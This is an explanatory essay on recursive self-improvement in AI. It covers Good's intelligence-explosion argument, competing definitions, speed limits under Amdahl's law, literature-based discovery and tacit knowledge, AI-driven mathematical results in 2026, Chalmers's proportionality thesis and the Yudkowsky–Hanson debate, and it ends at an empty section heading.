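# Recursive self-improvement: whether a superior reasoner could outpace human knowledge and invent its successor

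## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The idea dates from the 1960s and was pure speculation for most of the time since. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that it has only recently come to seem plausible, because current systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and stay on track through long tasks. AI companies have started to pursue it, and many of the people involved are worried about doing so.

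Most discussions begin with the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

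The argument depends mostly on the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything must also beat them at designing machines. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone can build such a machine, or how much better its successor would be. The passage also doesn't mention knowledge. People who make the argument now usually add that a machine that thinks much faster than people, and has absorbed everything they have written down, would know things they do not. Good was fairly cautious about speed. In the extracts collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he expects computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thinks an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a great many things in parallel.

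In its current form, then, the argument makes four claims:

1. A machine can out-think people.
2. Speed and complete reading give that machine knowledge which people lack.
3. The machine can design a better machine.
4. The better machine can repeat the step, and so can its successors, without the gains fizzling out.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Someone might grant that a machine can out-think any mathematician but doubt that it will learn much about chemistry from reading alone. Someone else might expect one better machine, or three, and then a plateau. Good did not argue for the repetition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that the famous passage only implies a process in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think that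 Good reached his conclusion too quickly at this point. If ideas become harder to find, or if the work has to wait for something that AI cannot supply, a machine could design better machines without causing an explosion.

### How a lab builds an AI model today

Designing a successor is messier than drawing up a blueprint. It helps to know the steps involved, because an AI system could take over some of them long before it took over all of them.

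A modern AI model is a very large network of numbers, which a computer adjusts until the network does its job well. Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different arrangement of the network, a better mix of data, or a way to make the adjustments with less computation. Many ideas fail, so researchers first try them out on small models. The computing power that a lab uses to test research ideas is called experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is often a large part of a lab's total computing power.

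Whatever survives goes into the main training run. The model processes an enormous amount of text and tries to predict each next word. After every batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the right words more likely. Surprisingly, models develop sophisticated capabilities simply from learning to predict the next word across varied data, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. The computing power used for this run is called training compute.

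The model then undergoes further training. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for recent gains in coding and mathematics. In this method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. When an answer is right, the training reinforces the kind of text that led to it. Code suits this method very well, which is one reason AI has become useful to the people who build it. Salvaggio, a sceptic, warns that progress on checkable tasks need not bring progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would require.

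Finally, the lab tests the model's safety and ability. Two measures of ability are common in this subject. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Cunningham and colleagues describe both measures as flawed, and use the ECI for their own calculations.

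A lab that wants a better model can buy more training compute, or it can raise its algorithmic efficiency, which means getting by with less computing power for the same level of capability. The gains from better methods have been large. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better methods are also where an AI researcher could contribute most directly, since finding them takes thought and experiments, while more chips take factories and power stations. (An AI researcher needs computing power just to run. The usual name for that is inference compute, and it could run short like anything else.)

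The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, reports that AI agents already do some of this work. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. They write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

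### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use the term inconsistently, and they have a point.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Smiths used hammers to make better hammers, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition this broad would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* uses the same observation to argue that machines that build machines are less revolutionary than they look, because the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones. That may be fair as history, but so broad a definition can't help decide whether AI is a special case.

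A second group of writers uses the term for research in which AI does a real share of the work. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes leading companies as having begun this kind of research, with each generation of systems contributing to the next. Ord deliberately uses the term broadly, to cover cases where AI does anything from a little of the work to all of it, where systems edit their own files or build a new model from scratch, and where gains explode or quickly die away.

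The AI Security Institute uses "recursive self-improvement" much more narrowly, only for full automation, where the process needs no human intervention. It calls the growing delegation of research work to AI "AI R&D automation".

Whether a use of AI counts as recursive self-improvement can depend on the definition. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says its developers use AI to write more than 80% of their code. Nobody in this disagreement disputes that figure, but the practice counts as early-stage recursive self-improvement under Ord's definition and not under the AI Security Institute's. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that a researcher named Yang also thinks it does not qualify, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and have to check the results line by line.

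Some computer scientists focus more on what improves than on how much of the work people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", used it to mean an improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance at a task, according to the history in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) distinguishes three cases. An agent that revises its plan during a job is adapting. If it also learns from one job to the next, but through a fixed update procedure, it is self-evolving. Recursive self-improvement begins when experience changes the update procedure too, as when a student finds a better way to study rather than just learning more chemistry. By this standard, much automated research would not qualify, however much it sped up the work.

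The word "self" is also misleading because it suggests a single program rewriting its own code, a picture that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects. The loop can span a whole research operation, including AI agents, people, automatic tests and a lot of hardware, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A model that helps its developers for an afternoon has not shown that it can sustain this process.

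In September 2026 thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed a five-level scale in place of a single threshold. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels. At Level 1 AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2 it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Level 3 it decides what the model learns next, and at Level 4 it decides how the model adapts once it is in use. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers on this scale and put 75.4% of them at the two lowest levels and 5.9% at the highest. These figures classify what papers are about, so the 5.9% does not show that AI has reached Level 5, and sustained gains from one model generation to the next remain an open problem. The scale measures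 who controls the process, not how fast it goes. Even at Level 5 people may set the objectives and veto a release.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term and define narrower ones. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs, and AI has had feedback loops for a long time. "R&D automatability" is a stricter condition, which requires that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company could meet this condition and still employ its researchers, because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

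The most practical definition of recursive self-improvement for weighing evidence is AI doing some or all of the work of building better AI. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from partial automation, including studies of uplift, which is how much more work people get done with AI than without it. A definition that required full automation would exclude that evidence.

### Faster progress, self-sustaining acceleration and singularity

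If AI does help to build better AI, several quite different things could happen next, and popular accounts tend to merge them. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptic's essay, describes a belief widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs that combines at least three claims: AI will improve itself, this will lead to a "fast takeoff", and the takeoff will create a technological Singularity.

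In the mildest outcome, AI speeds up research by a fixed amount, perhaps doubling its pace. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger outcome, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. This condition matters because AI progress to date has come with rapidly growing supplies of chips and money, and acceleration that depended on that growth would end when the growth did. A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is a point in finite time at which a model's curve goes to infinity.

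Some made-up figures bring out the difference. Imagine that algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every 12 months, and that outside inputs then stay fixed.

| Outcome | Months for each of the next five doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress only | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 months | 600 months |
| Self-sustaining acceleration, no singularity | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 | about 35 months | about 62 months |
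| Singularity | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | just under 24 months | just under 24 months |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an unlimited number of them fits into 24 months. In the middle row, the doublings also keep getting faster, but their times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so the curve never becomes vertical. Ord argues that the common way of modelling self-improvement overlooks this middle case, because the standard growth equation produces a singularity whenever growth is faster than exponential.

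Ord is also unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity will reach infinity. Modellers expect their equations to stop fitting before then. A singularity is therefore a property of an equation, and finding one in a model does not predict that it will occur in the world. One physical obstacle is the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from an AI system to the successor it helped to build. A singularity requires generation times to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each new model needs even a week of training, the pattern in the bottom row cannot continue for long.

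The phrase "intelligence explosion" does not fit neatly into these distinctions. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for a runaway feedback loop that results in extremely fast progress. Their meaning is closer to ordinary usage, in which the phrase describes a period when AI improves faster and faster because AI is doing the improving. Such a period could be short, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that acceleration at one time does not imply acceleration forever. Eth and Davidson ask whether the returns to software research, usually written *r*, are greater or less than 1. Here *r* is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest models, progress accelerates by itself if *r*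 is above 1 and fades if it is below.

Even the mildest outcome is important. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's safety policy places fully automated AI research at its "Critical" threshold. One reported indicator is that improvements from one model generation to the next consistently take a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. A steady fivefold speed-up would meet that test without any further acceleration.

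### Two objections

The first objection is that long-range technology forecasts, those made ten or more years ahead, have often been wrong. For example, Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

The other comes from fusion power, which enthusiasts have promised within a few decades since the 1950s. A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new one is. If fusion belongs in the reference class for self-improving AI, then a sound principle and confident experts are rather weak evidence that such AI will arrive.

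Both objections mainly concern how far to trust the argument, especially its dates, rather than any step in it. Someone could accept all four claims and still not expect the machine until 2150.

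## What faster thinking and complete reading would add

The argument depends on a machine that is both fast and well read, but a machine could be either one without the other.

### How much speed is worth

Good based his figure of a million on hardware speed. He thought large computers would surely reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, roughly a million times the rate of the brain. Ordinary processors reached that rate in 2000. But pulse rate alone doesn't determine how fast a machine thinks. By Good's count, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and they work simultaneously. A computer that did one thing at a time could pulse a million times faster than a brain and still take longer to recognise a face.

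Vinge (1993) makes a better argument, based on simulation, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution would. He argues that a machine that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. How well this works depends on how good the simulation is, since someone with a wrong idea of how a protein folds can imagine the experiment a million times and still get the same wrong answer.

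Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, himself saw a limit to what speed can add. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. In one of their days, the prisoner has about 2,700 years of thought, which ought to be enough to find some "helpful advice" that gets the door open. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" because it only speeds up a human mind. A dog's mind sped up in the same way might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight. Speed multiplies whatever ability a mind already has, so we can't tell from pulse rates whether a machine has the ability of a scientist or a dog.

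Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats speed as part of the self-improvement loop. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but never in faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to speed up its own processing, which would bring the next gains sooner. In his most explosive scenario, the AI begins by rewriting its software or getting more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Later it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in seventy-two hours. Even this AI has to wait for the delivery, and at a million times human speed, those three days would amount to about 8,200 years of thinking time.

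The cost of such waits is a matter of arithmetic. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that when engineers speed up one part of a job, the parts they leave alone soon take up nearly all the time. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and *s* the number of times faster the thinking becomes. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

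In a 100-week project split evenly between thinking and waiting for experiments, making the thinking 1,000 times faster would cut it from 50 weeks to about eight hours. The waiting would still take 50 weeks, so the project would go just under twice as fast.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
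| 50% | 1.8 times | just under 2 times | just under 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | just under 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | just under 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

In the top row, going from ten times faster to a million times faster improves the result by only a tenth.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup of a fixed plan of work, but a faster thinker could change the plan. John Gustafson made a similar point about computers in 1988. People who get a bigger machine tend to take on bigger problems, and the share of the work that the machine can speed up grows. A fast thinker could likewise put far more thought into choosing each experiment. If better planning halved the waiting in the example above, the project would take about 25 weeks, a fourfold gain instead of a twofold one. Running experiments side by side would help too, given enough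 equipment. The law is still a serious problem for anyone who expects a million-fold faster thinker to move a whole field a million times faster, because planning can't shorten some waits, such as a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

The table is also based on the assumption that ten times as much thinking produces ten times the results. Yudkowsky describes a position, not his own, that results grow only with the logarithm of effort, because researchers search vast spaces and the easy discoveries run out quickly. On that view, millions of John von Neumanns would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

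### What complete reading could find

Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which is about one every four minutes, day and night, for seventy years. Even a 1960s machine could store that many. He thought that finding the right one at the right moment was much harder, and that recall was the part of human memory that came close to magic.

A machine with that kind of recall, and a far larger store, might notice things that no human reader could. The best-known evidence for this comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, who wrote *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* in 1986. Suppose one paper shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone who read both could infer that A may affect C. If the papers belong to fields whose researchers don't read each other's work, nobody draws the conclusion, even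 though both papers are publicly available.

Swanson's real example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes small blood vessels clamp down, so that the fingers and toes turn white and go numb. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped together too readily. A separate body of papers, on dietary fish oil, reported that it thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump and made blood vessels less prone to constrict. The two groups of researchers weren't writing about each other's subjects. Swanson put their findings together and, without doing an experiment or treating any patients, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

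In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. The oil delayed attacks in the cold for people with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs by itself, but not for people whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

This is good evidence that reading alone can produce a new and correct idea. But the trial also showed which patients would benefit, which Swanson's reading had not. And a few famous cases are weak evidence of how much more could be found in the existing literature. Swanson found a second link, between magnesium and migraine, and researchers who build software for this kind of discovery have often tested their programs by checking whether they can find his links again. The number of possible connections between papers is enormous and most of them are worthless, so a reader who finds them all still has to decide which ones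 to test in a trial.

Sometimes the literature contains the complete answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved". In some cases mathematicians had solved the problem years earlier, and somebody had only found or checked the old solution.

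### What reading would miss

Some knowledge is never written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and descriptions of it were in print. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that he found nobody who had built a working one from the published literature alone. The laboratories that succeeded had personal contact with people who already had a working laser. A go-between who had read all the papers but never built one did not help, and even good contacts did not guarantee success.

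Some of this was ordinary competition, since laboratories did not always volunteer what they knew. But often the knowledge was tacit, meaning the builders could not have written the instructions down because they didn't know which details mattered. For instance, the length of certain electrical leads turned out to be important, but a builder whose leads happened to be short had no reason to mention it.

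A machine that had read every physics journal in 1972 would have been in much the same position as the laboratories that failed. The first builders had learned by trial and error what the journals lacked. A machine that could build lasers could do the same, but only as fast as it could build them, so Amdahl's problem applies again.

Other facts are not yet known to anyone. Before 2012, no amount of reading would have revealed the mass of the Higgs boson, because the theory did not determine it and physicists had to measure it.

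### Mathematics in 2026

Speed and reading first took a machine past what people know in 2026, in mathematics. Mathematics was a likely place for this to happen because a proof needs no laboratory, a computer can check it, and mathematicians write down more of what they need than laser builders do.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, gives a sense of the pace. It says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at it. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of these zeros that lie on the line.

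On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Navier–Stokes is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The model's progress surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

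On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42%, the release included complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

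One of the manuscripts proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at each edge of the vertical strip that contains the nontrivial zeros. The new result excludes an eighth of the strip's width on each side.

Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had earlier written in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Several independent programs then checked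 the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

This was joint work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the October release that a machine can out-think people unaided, though the problem was far more famous.

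Other problems were solved in the same months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) estimates that AI, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. Most of the 372 October results are general proofs. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples, or 21%. A fast machine might find a counterexample just by trying a great many cases, since a single case is enough to refute a general statement.

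### Was it speed or reading?

Faster thinking and wider reading probably both contributed, and it is hard to separate their effects. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the failed attempts took as much computing power as the successful ones, the total was more like 32 hours per problem. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours amounts to between 1 and 20 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A person speaking 150 words a minute would need between two weeks and ten months of full-time work to talk through that much text. By this crude measure, the model thinks tens or hundreds of times faster than a mathematician, but nowhere near a million times faster. This suggests that speed can't be the whole explanation, because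 mathematicians had already spent far more than ten months on many of these problems.

The signs of wide reading are fairly clear. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, a quite different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers in its solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's opinion, could hardly be farther apart. Swanson made a very similar connection with fish oil, but his led to a suggestion for a trial rather than a proof. The manuscript on the zeta function also describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although this required a new tool.

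In other cases the model took a different approach from the existing literature. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether any algorithm could decide, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. They were stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers inside the fractions. The proof in the October release doesn't use that definition, as Leech and colleagues explain, and relies on two other new results from the same release. Sauer recognised his own work in two of the solutions but still called them deeply creative.

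Both claims have therefore held up for mathematics. djbinder calls current systems "superhuman" at solving open problems. That seems right even though the October model failed on more than nine-tenths of the problems it tried, because people had failed on all of them. Some of the new knowledge is also beyond people because of its length. Reading the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half. Mathematicians can be sure that the hypothesis is true, but they still have to work out why.

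### From proofs to experiments

Other sciences may not advance in the same way or as quickly. The October model worked on questions that people had already formulated, and a computer could check much of its output. Nearly all of the work was thinking, so Amdahl's law put little limit on how much a faster thinker could speed it up. In medicine, a model might find a thousand connections as plausible as Swanson's, but doctors would then need a thousand trials to test them.

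AI research falls somewhere between the two. It is an experimental science, because researchers mostly find out whether a new training method works by running it. But the experiments run on computers, so an AI agent can launch many at a time by itself, and each one leaves a complete record. More computing power can shorten the wait for results, if the lab has enough of it. Small experiments can mislead, however, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and checking that takes a large run.

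Tacit knowledge should also be less of an obstacle than it was for the laser builders. Engineers know things about training runs that they have never written down, and companies keep a good deal from outsiders. But an AI system that works inside a company can read the code, the logs and the failed experiments, where the equivalent of the short electrical leads may well be recorded. Tests of AI systems on actual research tasks can show how much this access helps.

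Success in the mathematics of computing also doesn't automatically make computers more useful. One of the October results is a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers constantly use to split a signal into its frequencies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to put the method into practice soon, because the improvement is so tiny, and he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. He does expect uses to follow once people understand the ideas. The delay matters because a theorem about algorithms speeds up self-improvement only when it makes a real training run cheaper or better.

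Training each model also takes time. OpenAI had a model that could solve famous problems within 24 days of starting to train it. If every generation took that long, the self-improvement loop could run at most about fifteen times a year, even if the thinking in between took no time.

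## Whether a superior reasoner could design a better one

Fifteen generations a year would achieve little if each new machine were barely better than the last at designing machines. The argument addresses this in its third and fourth claims, that the machine can design a better one and that its successors can repeat the step. Philosophers and AI theorists debated both claims long before anyone could test them.

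### Chalmers's argument

The most careful version comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

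If all three premises are true, there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters", so a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest would not refute his argument.

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, which people could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he relies on what he calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce something more intelligent. Human reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

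The third premise contains Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some margin. It can then design a better machine than they could, so the new machine will be more intelligent than the AI+ by at least the same margin. That machine can do the same, and so on up to AI++. Each step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

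The argument is logically valid. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the increases in intelligence might keep shrinking, so that intelligence approaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that his definitions already require every machine in the chain to surpass its designer by at least a fixed margin. They do, but this leaves open whether anyone can build such machines.

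At a discussion Chalmers held in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience showed how little Good's argument establishes by replacing the machine in his passage with a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects that to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains eventually limit how much they can improve.

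The two arguments have the same form, so any difference between them must come from the facts about teachers and machines. Philosophers can identify the proportionality thesis as the key premise, but they can't establish by argument alone that it is true, because that depends on how hard it is to design the next machine. Chalmers thought his case might depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles in a symposium focused on it.

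### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers discusses several ways the thesis could fail. Human intelligence might already be near a ceiling, or more intelligent machines might not be better designers. The possibility he takes most seriously is diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on.

The damage depends on how quickly the gains shrink. In every row of the made-up figures below, the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and only the later gains differ.

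| Each gain compared with the one before | Ability after 10 generations | Ability in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.6 times | no limit |
| 2% smaller | 2.4 times | about 130 times |
| 5% smaller | 2.2 times | about 7 times |
| Half as big | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

In the bottom row, the machines never get more than about 21% better than the first one, so the conclusion fails. The proportionality thesis is also false in the second row, but the machines there still end up more than a hundred times better. Chalmers uses a hundredfold increase as his example of what might count as AI++. So a critic has to show that the gains would shrink fast, not just that they would shrink.

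After ten generations, shown in the middle column, the top three rows are still close together, although one has no limit and another stops at seven. This is a problem for both sides, because someone who watched the first ten machines would find it hard to tell which row they were in.

Chalmers supports his thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He observes that the difference in their design ability is relatively small, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability,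 since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

Chalmers has a better answer to the second criticism than to the first, because his argument doesn't really need the word "intelligence". A reviewer for IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, complained after one of his talks that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in the paper, then shows how the argument can do without them. It requires only an ability that meets two conditions. As the ability grows, the power to create systems with that ability must grow at least proportionally, and other abilities that people care about must grow too. In 2010 Chalmers suggested programming, which was a good choice, since AI now writes much of the code at AI companies. That doesn't settle whether better programming also brings better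 judgement about what to program.

### Reinvesting the gains

Yudkowsky's case for expecting large returns starts from a nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago assembled a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. It dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down.

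The reaction in the pile grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky explains that if *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. He uses the example to separate two things that are easy to confuse, the size of the return on each round and the time before anyone can reinvest it, and does not claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI that improves its own code can reinvest at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

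Yudkowsky bases his expectation of a high return on human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout the few million years between *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, and modern humans. He sees no sign in the fossils that each improvement in the brain took ten times as long as the one before, so a roughly constant effort produced fairly steady gains. If the improved mind takes over the work of improvement, the effort rises with every gain, and progress should speed up. He expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck early or to start growing very fast, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

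This argument makes clever use of thin evidence. The evidence comes from a single line of descent, and Yudkowsky accepts that the difficulty of evolving a brain and the difficulty of engineering an AI almost certainly follow different curves. There is also a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the fossils, so our own history may make the job look easier than it is. The argument gives some reason to doubt that difficulty rises sharply just above the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens fifty generations later.

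### A great many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one AI could race ahead in this way. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint the blog posts in which they argued about it in 2008. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.)

Hanson asks the reader to imagine a venture capitalist considering a proposal from a company called UberTool. The company plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the results to itself until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade anyone to invest. He counts no more than three episodes in human history when tools improved each other so strongly that the growth rate of the world economy changed substantially.

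Hanson's real-life UberTool is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this excellent start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

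Hanson applies the same reasoning to minds. According to notes from a conversation with the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016), he expects the brain to resemble other complex systems, such as economies and large programs, which typically improve through small changes to many details. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he grants that people often boil an academic field down to a few simple essentials, but he expects intelligence to be more like living things and industry, which progress through lots of little things.

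Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. The mouse and the word processor helped with part of the team's work, but the same human brains still did the inventing. An AI that improved its own reasoning would be improving the part that does the inventing, which Engelbart's tools left unchanged.

Another answer is that self-improvement can continue even if each innovation is small. If progress takes ten thousand small insights, AI systems could look for them, and each one they found would make the search slightly easier. Hanson's own research allows for something like this. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson's model of an economy run by simulated human brains has the whole economy doubling in a matter of months. So Hanson also expects fast change, but spread across many firms and machines, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside a single project.

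Later events have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which tries to score their debate, treats the failure of Cyc as one of the easier points to award to Yudkowsky. Cyc was a project to build machine intelligence by entering a vast number of facts by hand, and Hanson had thought well of it. General learning methods turned out to matter more than accumulating details. But the labs that use those methods now improve them much as Hanson would expect, by testing many modest changes and keeping the ones that work.

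### Intelligence and its surroundings

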